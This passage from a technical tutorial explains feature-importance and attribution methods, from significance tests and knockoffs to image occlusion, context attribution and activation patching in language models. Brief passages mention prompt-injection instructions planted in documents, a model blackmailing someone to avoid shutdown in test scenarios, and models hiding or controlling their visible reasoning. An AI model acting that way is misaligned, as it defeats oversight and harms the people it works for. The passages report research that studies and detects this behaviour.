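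The researchers also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The average of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. Two proteins linked to insulin and fat mass, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out when the researchers scored the averaged model. When they instead averaged the scores from the separate models, the error bars largely overlapped zero. The true scores are unknown, so agreement with known biology is only modest support for the method. The method doesn't suit an audit of a single model already in use.

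### Why a true score of zero is hard to test

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the feature doesn't matter. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A test at the 5% level should flag 5% of useless features by mistake. In the example with 1,000 rows, a t-test divides the score of 0.02 by its standard error to get 1.26, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.10.

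This calculation fails for refitting when the true score is zero. As the training data grow, the models with and without the useless feature converge on the same predictions. The average change in loss and its standard deviation both shrink towards zero, and their ratio depends on the remaining training error.

Linear regression shows how. Suppose a useless feature X has variance 1 and is independent of the others, and the model gives it a small coefficient b by chance. Deleting it changes the squared error in one row by

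e² − (e − bX)² = 2ebX − b²X².

This has mean −b² and, if e has standard deviation σ, a standard deviation of about 2σ|b|. With n test rows, the t-statistic is centred on −|b|√n/(2σ) instead of zero. With m training rows, b is typically about σ/√m, so the centre is about −½√(n/m), and collecting more data of both kinds doesn't bring it closer to zero. If n and m are equal, a test at the 5% level flags about 2.5% of useless features and also misses more weakly useful ones.

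With flexible models, the error can go the other way. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, tested refitting on simulated classification data with seven useless features. Refitting flagged useless features 33 times out of 70 over ten experiments at the 5% level, when a correct test would average 3.5. The test set had 500,000 rows, so the choice of rows added very little variation. The test was probably detecting which of two training runs happened to produce the better network, and each run has a roughly even chance of doing so.

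Shuffling has a different problem. A useless feature's true score may not be zero, as with the model that mistakenly put some weight on air temperature. More test rows then only make the analyst more confident that air temperature matters. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) derives this effect for linear models in general. The paper also reports a simulation of 300 rows with 100 features in correlated blocks. As the correlation rose, tests based on shuffling flagged more than 5% of the useless features, while tests based on conditional replacement stayed at the intended rate.

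### Comparing a feature with noise

A simple check is to add a column of random numbers to the data, train the model and see which real features score higher than the noise. One column gives only weak evidence, because a useless feature with the same distribution scores higher than it half the time. With 19 noise columns, such a feature ranks first among the 20 only 5% of the time.

The comparison is fair only if the noise resembles the feature in everything except relevance, including its correlations with other features. In the random forest that Burk and colleagues trained, air temperature was useless, but its shuffling score would have been higher than the scores of any number of independent noise columns.

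Extra noise columns can also make a model more accurate. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, simulated 100 rows with five useful features and a very noisy target. They trained bagged trees, which average the predictions of trees trained on random samples of the rows. At the lowest signal level, the error kept falling as they added noise columns, up to 250. With about 25 noise columns, the bagged trees outperformed the best random forest trained on the original features.

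Trees sometimes split on the noise columns instead of weak features, so each real feature influences fewer trees and the average depends less on chance patterns in the training sample. Mentch and Zhou connect this to ridge regression, which limits overfitting by shrinking a linear model's coefficients. For one kind of least-squares model, adding many noise columns with tiny variances is equivalent to ridge regression in the limit.

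A rise in error after deleting a feature doesn't show that the feature carried information. Mentch and Zhou ran a published refitting test on features that were pure noise. When the target was very noisy and they tested many noise features together, the test found them important nearly 30% of the time at the 5% significance level.

Replacing the features with fresh noise before retraining, instead of deleting them, kept the rate near 5%. This comparison is fairer because both models have the same number of columns and the same protection from overfitting, so they differ only in the information available to them. It tests whether the feature helps more than a random substitute would.

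However, the substitute has to come from the right distribution. When Mentch and Zhou used independent noise to replace noise features that had a correlation of 0.7 with a useful feature, the test again flagged those noise features far too often, except when the target was extremely noisy. *Conditional independence testing* (2019) proposes a test with this weakness. It shuffles a feature in both the training and test data, retrains the model, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of retrained models whose error is no higher than the original model's.

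### Tests that train only one model

*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) presents a test called conditional predictive impact, which doesn't require retraining the model. It replaces a feature in the held-out rows with its knockoff, an artificial copy made without using the target (described in the section on correlated features). It then applies a one-sided t-test to the changes in loss, or an exact test if the test set is small.

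This t-test avoids the problem with refitting. If the feature is useless, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so in any row the loss is as likely to rise by a given amount as to fall by the same amount. The expected change is then exactly zero, even for a badly overfitted model. If the model ignores the feature, every change is zero and no test is needed. Valid knockoffs are hard to make, especially for data that mix numbers and categories, as *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out.

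*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) replaces the t-test with many conditional draws. The analyst computes the loss on the real held-out data, then replaces the feature with a new draw K times and computes the loss each time. If c of these losses are no higher than the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(K + 1). With K = 999 and c = 4, it is 0.005. The rows and the model stay the same for every draw.

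The p-value is valid for any model, and a poor model only makes useful features harder to detect. But errors in the estimated conditional distribution can produce false positives. To counter this, Tansey and colleagues estimate the distribution on many resampled datasets and weight the draws to make the test conservative, so that it is more likely to miss useful features than to report false ones. With K draws per feature, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so testing 1,000 features at a threshold of 0.05/1,000 requires at least 19,999 draws per feature.

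The analyst can also use knockoffs to select features without p-values. The analyst makes a knockoff of every feature, trains one model on the originals and knockoffs together, and subtracts each knockoff's score from the score of its original. For a useless feature, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. If 40 features have differences above some threshold and 3 have differences below its negative, the estimated share of false positives among the 40 is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. The analyst chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate within a limit. This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The 1 added to the count of negative differences makes this guarantee hold in finite samples.

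With a limit of 10%, the method can't select fewer than ten features, since 1/10 is already 10%. Watson and Wright point out that it needs many features to work reliably and gives no confidence interval for any of them. Tansey and colleagues add that the analyst has to plan for knockoffs before training, and that doubling the number of inputs may make the model less accurate.

Giesecke and colleagues introduced AICO, a test that masks a feature with a fixed value, usually its training mean, and counts the rows in which the model does better with the real value. It doesn't need knockoffs or conditional draws. If the median improvement is zero, the count behaves like the number of heads from one fair coin toss per row. With 1,000 rows, a count above 526 is significant at the 5% level. In the three-feature example where e has variance 1, the expected counts are 750 for water temperature, 648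 for nutrients and 0 for air temperature.

On simulated regression data with 12 relevant features, AICO found all 12 in each of ten experiments and never flagged the seven useless ones. The holdout randomization test also found all 12 and flagged useless features 4 times out of 70, about the rate expected from a correct 5% test. AICO was more than a thousand times faster than refitting.

But none of the useless features in these simulations was correlated with a relevant one. In the model 1.5X1 + X2 + 0.5X3, the real air temperature improves the prediction in 54.5% of rows, so with 1,000 rows AICO would usually flag it. That is correct for the model, which predicts better with real air temperatures than with their mean, but it doesn't show that air temperature adds information about the algae. The median can also miss rare effects. If the analyst masks an allergy with the most common value,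 "no allergy", nothing changes for most patients, so the median is zero no matter how much the allergy matters for the rest.

### Choosing a test

The methods test different null hypotheses, and their costs differ greatly. A pass in this table means running the model once on the whole test set, and d is the number of features:

| Method | Null hypothesis | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
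| Noise columns | The feature scores no higher than noise | The noise matches the feature's distribution and correlations | One training run with extra columns |
| Refitting with a t-test | Deleting the feature doesn't raise the error | The spread of the changes doesn't vanish | d extra training runs |
| Replacing and retraining | The feature helps no more than a random substitute | The substitutes are realistic | At least d extra training runs |
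| Conditional predictive impact | The model does no better with the feature than with its knockoff | Valid knockoffs and enough test rows | A knockoff sampler and d + 1 passes |
| Holdout randomization test | The feature adds no information about the target to the other features | An accurate conditional distribution | d conditional samplers and d × K + 1 passes |
| Knockoff selection | The same, for each feature | Knockoffs that are valid for all features jointly | A knockoff sampler and one training run with 2d features |
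| AICO | The median improvement is not positive | Independent rows and a continuous distribution of changes with a single median | d + 1 passes |

Conditional predictive impact and the holdout randomization test are usually better for supporting a claim about the data, if the analyst can draw realistic replacements. AICO tests whether a particular model benefits from a feature, with little computation.

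All methods that produce p-values need a correction when the analyst tests many features. With 20 useless features and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni-Holm correction limits that chance, while the Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate in exploratory work and using the stricter Bonferroni-Holm correction to confirm a specific claim.

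The *xplainfi* package lets users run shuffling, conditional replacement, refitting and SAGE side by side. It also includes the corrected t-test and conditional predictive impact. For data that mix numbers and categories, it can run conditional predictive impact with adversarial random forests instead of knockoffs.

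## Images and language models

A table of data is already divided into features, but the analyst has to choose the features of a photograph or document because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Common choices are patches of an image, passages of a prompt, sentences in a model's written reasoning, and activations, the numbers a network's internal layers compute on the way to an output. Features of all four kinds depend heavily on one another, so the problems with correlated features are more severe here.

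### Image patches

The oldest method, occlusion, slides a grey square over the picture and records how far the class probability falls at each position. Sarpong and Commey trace it to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. In 2017 Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the grey with conditional draws and called the result prediction difference analysis:

1. Take a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and the 14 × 14 patch around it.
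2. Draw new contents for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the ring of pixels between the two.
3. Run the network on the altered picture, repeat with ten draws, and average the class probability.
4. Give every pixel in the inner patch the log-odds difference between the original probability and this average.
5. Repeat for every position of the patch. A pixel's final score is its average over all the patches that contained it.

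The method assumes that a pixel depends mainly on its neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in the picture. The ring is only two pixels wide, so the method can fill in plausible colours but not a plausible object.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried marginal replacement, copying patches from the same place in other photographs. Judging by eye, they found that marginal replacement gave high scores to parts of a saxophone that are easy to predict from the pixels around them, while the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. They were surprised that replacing a single pixel measurably changed the prediction.

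The method is slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per picture depending on the network. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 215 × 215 positions for the patch, and ten draws at each position require 462,250 runs of the network. Seo and colleagues cut the time to about five seconds by dividing the picture into regions of similar colour, at five scales from 2 to 32 regions, which takes 62 runs. They filled each region with colours typical of the picture's border, since the border is usually background. In a photograph of two dogs, replacing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, and replacing the other dog had little effect.

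### What to put in the gap

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared four fillings on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced the pixels inside each bird's outline and counted how often a network still named the right class:

| Filling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
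| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

In inpainting, a generative model fills in a plausible background. Blurring removes too little information. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire pictures from a broader set of 2,000, the network's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

The low figure for noise doesn't show that noise is the best filling, because a filling can lower accuracy either by removing the bird or by making the picture look unnatural. In one photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with grey lowered the network's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Covering much of the background instead lowered it to 0.003, even though the car was still present. The picture's unnatural look is a likelier explanation than reliance on the background, because the probability fell less when an inpainter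 filled in the same area.

Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter was good at replacing a bird with background, but when they used it to fill in the background around a bird, it inserted feathers and beaks. Blücher and colleagues add that a single inpainted picture does not fit the theory of conditional replacement, which requires an average over many plausible fillings.

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to edit 44 drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska, in which a detector had found harbour seals. When they painted ice or water over the seals, the detector found nothing in 36 of the photographs. When they kept the seals and painted new surroundings, from deserts to offices, the detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 edited pictures, though it missed them in 32% of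 the beach scenes.

They conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals and hardly at all on context. The evidence about context is good, but the evidence about shape is weaker because painting over a whole seal also removes its colour and texture. When the generator painted boats in place of seals, the detector labelled ten of the 20 convincing boats as seals.

Such edits suit whole objects better than sliding patches. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues report a speed of 50,000 images in five days on one processor, or 8.6 seconds per image. At that speed, Zintgraf's 462,250 fillings for one photograph would take 46 days.

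A cheaper approach keeps the crude filling and corrects the output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that detected a brain tumour in a scan but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. They measure this bias by how far the mix of predicted classes shifts when they black out random patches. (Even an ideal model would show some shift, because with everything hidden it would always name the commonest class.)

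One remedy for the bias from masking replaces the class scores z with Wz + b. The matrix W and vector b are trained on pairs of original and masked inputs to minimise cross-entropy against the class the model chose for the original. The corrected output therefore estimates the probability of that class given the model's output on the masked input, which is close to the aim of conditional replacement. This correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole network on masked inputs did, and it works best with a separate W and b for each fraction of patches hidden. But the importance scores then describe the corrected model, so an auditor would have to check that it still behaves like the original on ordinary inputs.

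### When several patches carry the same evidence

Removing part of an image barely changes the prediction if the rest of the image is enough to make it, however well the gap is filled. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed parts of a photograph of two zebras, such as one animal's head, and tested five networks. Across all 15 combinations of network and removed part, the probability of "zebra" never fell by more than 0.0094, and in several cases it rose, because the remaining stripes were sufficient. This is the "or" example from the section on Shapley values, where removing either of two sufficient features changes nothing.

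Raw probability exaggerates the problem. In the VGG16 network, removing the head lowered the probability from 0.9999 to 0.9995, which looks negligible but divides the odds by about five. Gu and Tresp tried measuring the class scores before softmax, but the problem remained for some of the networks.

They proposed running the network on each patch alone, enlarged to fill the whole input. This measures a patch's pure effect instead of its full effect, in the terms of the section on Shapley values. If three features have the values 1, 1 and 0 and the model returns the largest, removing any one feature doesn't change the output, but their method gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network has to extrapolate more, because an enlarged patch looks unlike an ordinary photograph. They warn that the method doesn't suit networks trained on centred objects of a fixed size, such as handwritten digits.

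Another solution is to hide many regions at once in random combinations, so that some runs hide most of both zebras. LIME does this, as does Fel and colleagues' method, which calculates a total index for each region.

Hiding every small patch of a very large image takes too long. With patches 8 pixels wide, occlusion of an image 8,192 pixels wide takes more than a million runs of the model. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, search for the important patches instead. They divide the image into 16 squares and replace each in turn with a coarse, low-resolution copy of itself. If a square's effect is more than a quarter of the largest, they split it into four and repeat the process, down to squares 8 pixels wide. They then use another 127 runs with random masks to rank the regions that the search left unsplit.

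On artificial images of that size with one target, this took about 200 runs and nearly always found the target. On microscope slides of lymph nodes, which have billions of pixels each, it took a median of 176 runs and located tumours better than the other perturbation methods. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values, did better still. The coarse copy also worked better than plain grey. On photographs of industrial defects, it raised the share of positive scores that fell on the defect by 9 percentage points.

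If either of two tumours is enough for the diagnosis, hiding one changes little, so the search may never split the squares that contain them. Danese and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their test with up to 16 targets, the search found at least 95% of them, but no target was redundant because the classifier added up the evidence from each one.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews, where the signs of generation are spread across the whole frame. They compared 17 kinds of heatmap with maps that ignore the detector, such as random ones. When AI had edited one object in a real photograph, 12 of the 17 picked out regions that affected the detector's score more than the regions chosen by those maps. When AI had generated the entire picture, only 8 did.

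### Parts of a prompt

People often give a language model documents along with a question. Context attribution scores each passage by its effect on the model's response. The analyst deletes the passage, keeps the original response fixed, and has the model compute how probable that response would now be:

score = log p(response | question, all passages) − log p(response | question, all passages except this one).

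If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the response from 0.4 to 0.05, the passage's score is 3 bits. One run of the model gives the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the existing response, so the model doesn't have to write anything new.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes context attribution, which aims to find the passage that caused a model's statement, from ordinary citation, which points to a passage that supports it. If a model misreads a document and writes something false, no passage supports the statement, but deleting the misread passage should still make the statement less probable.

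Scoring passages one at a time takes one model run per passage. ContextCite instead deletes a random set of sentences in each run, and each sentence has a 50% chance of being kept. It records the log-odds of the response in each run and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the sentences' scores. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most coefficients to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

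Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it predicted the effect of further deletions as well as or better than single deletions, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. They also hid malicious instructions in the documents, such as an order to ignore everything else. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

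Random deletion also handles some redundancy. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the log-odds of the response are 4 if either is present and −4 if both are missing. Deleting one passage at a time gives each a score of 0. With random deletion, the log-odds average 4 when a given passage is present and 0 when it is absent, so each passage gets a coefficient of 4 before LASSO shrinks it slightly. But if ten passages state the fact, each gets only about 0.02, because a random selection rarely leaves out the other nine.

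A linear model can't show that two passages matter only together, as when one names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace. SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such interactions among up to about a thousand features, assuming that only a few interactions matter. ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX and reproduced the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score.

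Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept single deletion and made it faster in three ways:

- **Reusing computation.** Deleting a sentence doesn't affect the model's processing of the text before it, so a program can store and reuse that part. This saves about half the work and doesn't change the scores.
- **Starting with paragraphs.** The program deletes whole paragraphs first and then scores sentences only in the highest-ranked ones. On one dataset, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
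- **Using a smaller model.** A model with 8 billion parameters or fewer computes how probable the large model's response is. When Liu and colleagues used small models to discard half of the passages, they kept about 90% of the important ones.

Together these made the calculation up to 300 times faster for models of about 70 billion parameters. The last two rely on approximations that can fail. If two paragraphs contain the same crucial fact, both get low scores and the program may discard both. If it discards only one, a sentence in the other then looks essential because its duplicate is gone.

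Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of model runs needed to score a prompt's tokens doesn't have to grow with the prompt's length if the model meets a stability condition. To estimate every token's single-deletion score with an error proportional to ε, their algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many. They also prove that no algorithm of this general kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The experiments so far cover one small retrieval task, so the practical savings on a large model are still uncertain.

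### What a deleted passage can hide

Deleting words or replacing them with placeholders can leave text that no one would write. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and found the same kind of skewed predictions as with blacked-out patches. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the probability of the response with its probability when the information from one token is missing. By the rules of probability, the second probability is an average over all the tokens that could have stood there, weighted by how likely each is given the rest of the prompt, so the method applies conditional replacement to text.

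Repetition is another source of error. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that a model gives a token a higher probability when the token has already appeared in the prompt, and proves from this that a response which repeats part of the prompt gains log probability on average. So if a document contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" and the response repeats it, deleting the document makes the response less probable partly because the prompt no longer contains that exact wording. This raises the document's score, even though the model might still have given the right year without it. Scoring only the token "1932" reduces this problem, and ContextCite lets the analyst select which part of a response to score.

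The opposite error occurs when the model had already learned the fact in training. Deleting the document then changes little, even though the document supports the answer. The resulting low score is correct as a causal measure, but a reader who treats the scores as citations would wrongly conclude that the statement has no source. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines attribution in such cases.

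How a method averages over the response also matters. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) deletes one word of the prompt at a time and takes the absolute change in the mean log probability per token. A word therefore counts as influential whether deleting it makes the response more or less likely. Dividing by the number of tokens allows comparison between short and long responses, but it can hide a decisive change. If deleting a word lowers the log probability of one number in a 200-token response by 4 bits and changes nothing else, the score is only 0.02 bits.

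### Steps of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often over hundreds of sentences. To find out which sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had the model write them again:

1. Record the model's reasoning on a problem and divide it into sentences.
2. Cut the text just before one sentence and let the model continue 100 times, each time writing a new sentence and everything after it, up to a final answer.
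3. Cut the text just after the original sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Suppose 80% of the continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence, and 30% do when the model rewrites it. If all the other continuations give the same wrong answer, the divergence is 0.77 bits. Since the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, they also calculate a version that keeps only the rewrites with a different meaning.

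In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first binary digit is a zero that doesn't count. The decisive sentence proposed converting the number to decimal as another approach, without doing any arithmetic, and most continuations after it reached 19. Across a set of math problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt generally had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations.

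Rewriting a sentence is a form of conditional replacement. A language model defines a probability distribution over the next piece of text given the text so far, so a new sentence from the model is an exact draw from its own conditional distribution. The analyst doesn't have to estimate a sampler, which was the main difficulty with tables and images. The model also never continues from text it would not have generated.

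Unlike the earlier conditional scores, the resampling score uses a new sentence that depends only on the text before it, and the model also rewrites everything after it. If the later sentences stayed fixed, they would usually contain the result of the original step, and almost every step would score near zero. The resampling score therefore includes a sentence's effects on the text that follows.

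It also divides credit among the sentences so that the shares add up to a fixed total. Let pᵢ be the probability of a correct final answer after i sentences. On average, the next sentence leaves this probability unchanged, because pᵢ already averages over all the ways the text could continue. The changes from different sentences are therefore uncorrelated, and over many attempts at the problem their mean squares add up to p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the probability before the first sentence. If the model solves the problem half the time, the total is 0.25. Shapley values need an average over many orders to add up like this, but written text has only one order.

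The method takes a lot of computation. For reasoning with 150 sentences and 4,000 tokens, generating 100 continuations from each cut takes about 30 million tokens for a single problem. The results are still noisy, because the difference between two shares near 50%, each estimated from 100 continuations, has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

A larger problem is that the model may repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. In the follow-up *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues (2025) rewrote the text repeatedly until the idea stopped coming back. The model tended to repeat important planning statements, but removing them completely had large effects. In test scenarios where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, which is evidence that the stated reason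 wasn't the main cause. Sentences written by the researchers had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model produced itself, as expected from the argument about conditional replacement.

These scores are informative only if the model writes out its reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a model works out the answer internally, rewriting its sentences doesn't change the answer, and every step scores near zero. A low score is then weak evidence that a step was unnecessary to the computation, because the model may have carried it out without writing it down.

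### Hidden activations

Researchers disturb a model's activations to study computation that never appears as text. Zintgraf and colleagues had already proposed this for image networks in 2017. Their version replaces the value of one hidden unit with samples that depend on the rest of its layer, and records the change in a later unit.

The best-known method for language models is causal tracing, from Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It uses three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

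1. Run the model normally and store all its activations.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less probable. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the input.)
3. Run the model with the same noise again, but restore the activation at one token and one layer to its stored value.

An activation's score is the amount of lost probability that restoring it brings back. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.6 after the activation is restored, the score is 0.5.

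Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, on about 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. After further tests, they attributed most of this effect to the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and little of it to attention, which moves information between tokens. They concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers store facts, and they edited facts by changing weights there. But Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the tracing scores did not predict which layers were best to edit.

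Restoring an activation and removing it can give different results. If two activations both carry the name of the city and either is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, while removing either one has no effect. If the model needs both, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but removing either one loses it. Restoration is therefore similar to a pure effect and removal to a full effect, so detecting redundancy requires both.

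### Noise or another word

Causal tracing adds noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, which probably isn't enough to erase the subject. An embedding in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers. If these vary roughly independently between words, with standard deviation σ, two words are typically about 57σ apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 3σ along the line between them. A program could still identify the word by comparing the noisy embedding with the whole vocabulary. The noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" because the model was not trained on such inputs and processes them badly. This is another case of extrapolation, and it affects every later layer.

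The alternative is to swap the subject for another one with the same number of tokens, so that a prompt about the Eiffel Tower becomes a prompt about the Colosseum. Every embedding then belongs to a real word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two disturbances and found that they can point to different components:

- **Recalling facts.** Noise gave a stronger peak in the middle feed-forward layers than word swaps did, so part of the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported depends on the use of noise.
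- **Identifying a person.** In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary". Here noise and swaps picked out different sets of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words instead of adding noise, because noise can disrupt the model's normal mechanisms. They also recommend measuring the difference between two answers' raw scores instead of one answer's probability. When the disturbance has already pushed the answer's probability close to zero, that probability can't fall much further, so the analyst misses components that work against the answer.

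The analyst still has to choose the replacement word carefully, because a swap tests only the information that differs between the two prompts. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre would reveal nothing about how the model finds the city, since both are in Paris. Noise, by contrast, disturbs everything about the subject at once.

Testing each activation separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. They multiply the difference between an activation's values in the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effect of every activation in the model. As with small noise added to tabular data, the estimate is accurate only if the output is nearly linear between the two values. Kramár and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, showed that this method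 can miss important components where attention is saturated, and they proposed corrections.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studies how irrelevant text in a prompt harms a model's answers, and tests eight attention heads that copy words from earlier text. It sets a head's output to zero, replaces the output with that of a donor run, or blocks the head's attention to one stretch of text. The first two options match choices for replacing a column in a table, since zero is a constant replacement and a donor output is close to marginal replacement.

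The narrower edits help locate an effect, but they can change the output only slightly. When the prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, blocking attention lowered the raw score of the correct answer by 0.026 to 0.145 across five models. If the other scores stayed the same, the odds of that answer would fall by 3% to 13%.

The same work also tests what triggers the copying by swapping a word. Some heads, called induction heads, complete repeated patterns. After the sequence A B, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Replacing the first A with another word removes this cue. The copying heads then kept between 7% and 26% of their contribution to B, while a comparison group of induction heads kept between −1% and 4%. This suggests that the copying heads depend less on the repeated pattern than the comparison group does. None of the figures have error bars, however, so differences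 of a few percentage points may not be meaningful.

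## Checking whether the scores are right

Real data don't come with correct importance scores, so an analyst has to check a method indirectly. The first step is to test it on simulated data, where the correct scores are known. The analyst then uses deletion and retraining tests to check the scores of a real model. If the model's developer may have something to hide, the analyst also needs to check whether the model could distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones.

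### Simulated data

The analyst makes up a formula, generates data from it, trains a model and compares its scores with the correct ones. The correct scores depend on which quantity the method estimates. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, illustrate this with the target Y = ZW + e, where Z and W are independent standard normal features. A third feature, Q, is correlated with Z but isn't in the formula. If that correlation is 0.8, the correct scores are:

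| Quantity | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

A score of 0.11 for Q is therefore right for a Shapley value and wrong for a total index.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that take the labelled rows of a new table as input and make predictions without further training. They compared two of these models with three boosted-tree programs, which add up many small decision trees, and with the elastic net, a penalised linear model. They simulated 50 datasets for each of 48 scenarios, which varied in the number of training rows (200 or 1,000), the number of features (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs of features (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the type of formula. In each dataset, 60% of the features were unrelated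 to the target and some others were proxies like Q.

For each model, the researchers trained on one feature at a time, refitted without each feature, and computed conditional SAGE. They did not test shuffling. These are the average results for formulas with smooth curves:

| Quantity | Measure of success | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | Share of important features found | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
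| Total index | Rank correlation with the correct scores | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Shapley value | Rank correlation with the correct scores | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

The foundation models had their clearest advantage in the first row, but the boosted trees were handicapped there because they kept the settings chosen for the full set of features even when they trained on only one, which encourages overfitting. The foundation models did worse than the boosted trees in one difficult case, with 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and a formula made only of interactions. In that case, refitting found 67% and 57% of the important features with the two foundation models, and 75% with the average boosted-tree program. With the elastic net, refitting found only 37% of the important features across all the interaction scenarios, because the elastic net can't represent interactions and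 a score can't reflect a relationship that the model failed to learn.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also gave SAGE the true conditional distribution, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate, so the Shapley results are probably optimistic.

A method's failure on simple simulated data is good evidence against it, as when forests scored correlated features too highly in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. Success is weaker evidence, because real data may differ from the simulation in ways that matter. An analyst can reduce this difference by keeping the real feature columns and generating only the target from a formula. This preserves the real correlations, and the analyst still knows that any feature left out of the formula has a total index of zero.

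### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks the scores of the real model:

1. Rank the features by their scores for one prediction.
2. Record the model's output on the original input, then replace the top-ranked feature and record the output again.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Average the recorded outputs, and compare the result with the average for random orders.

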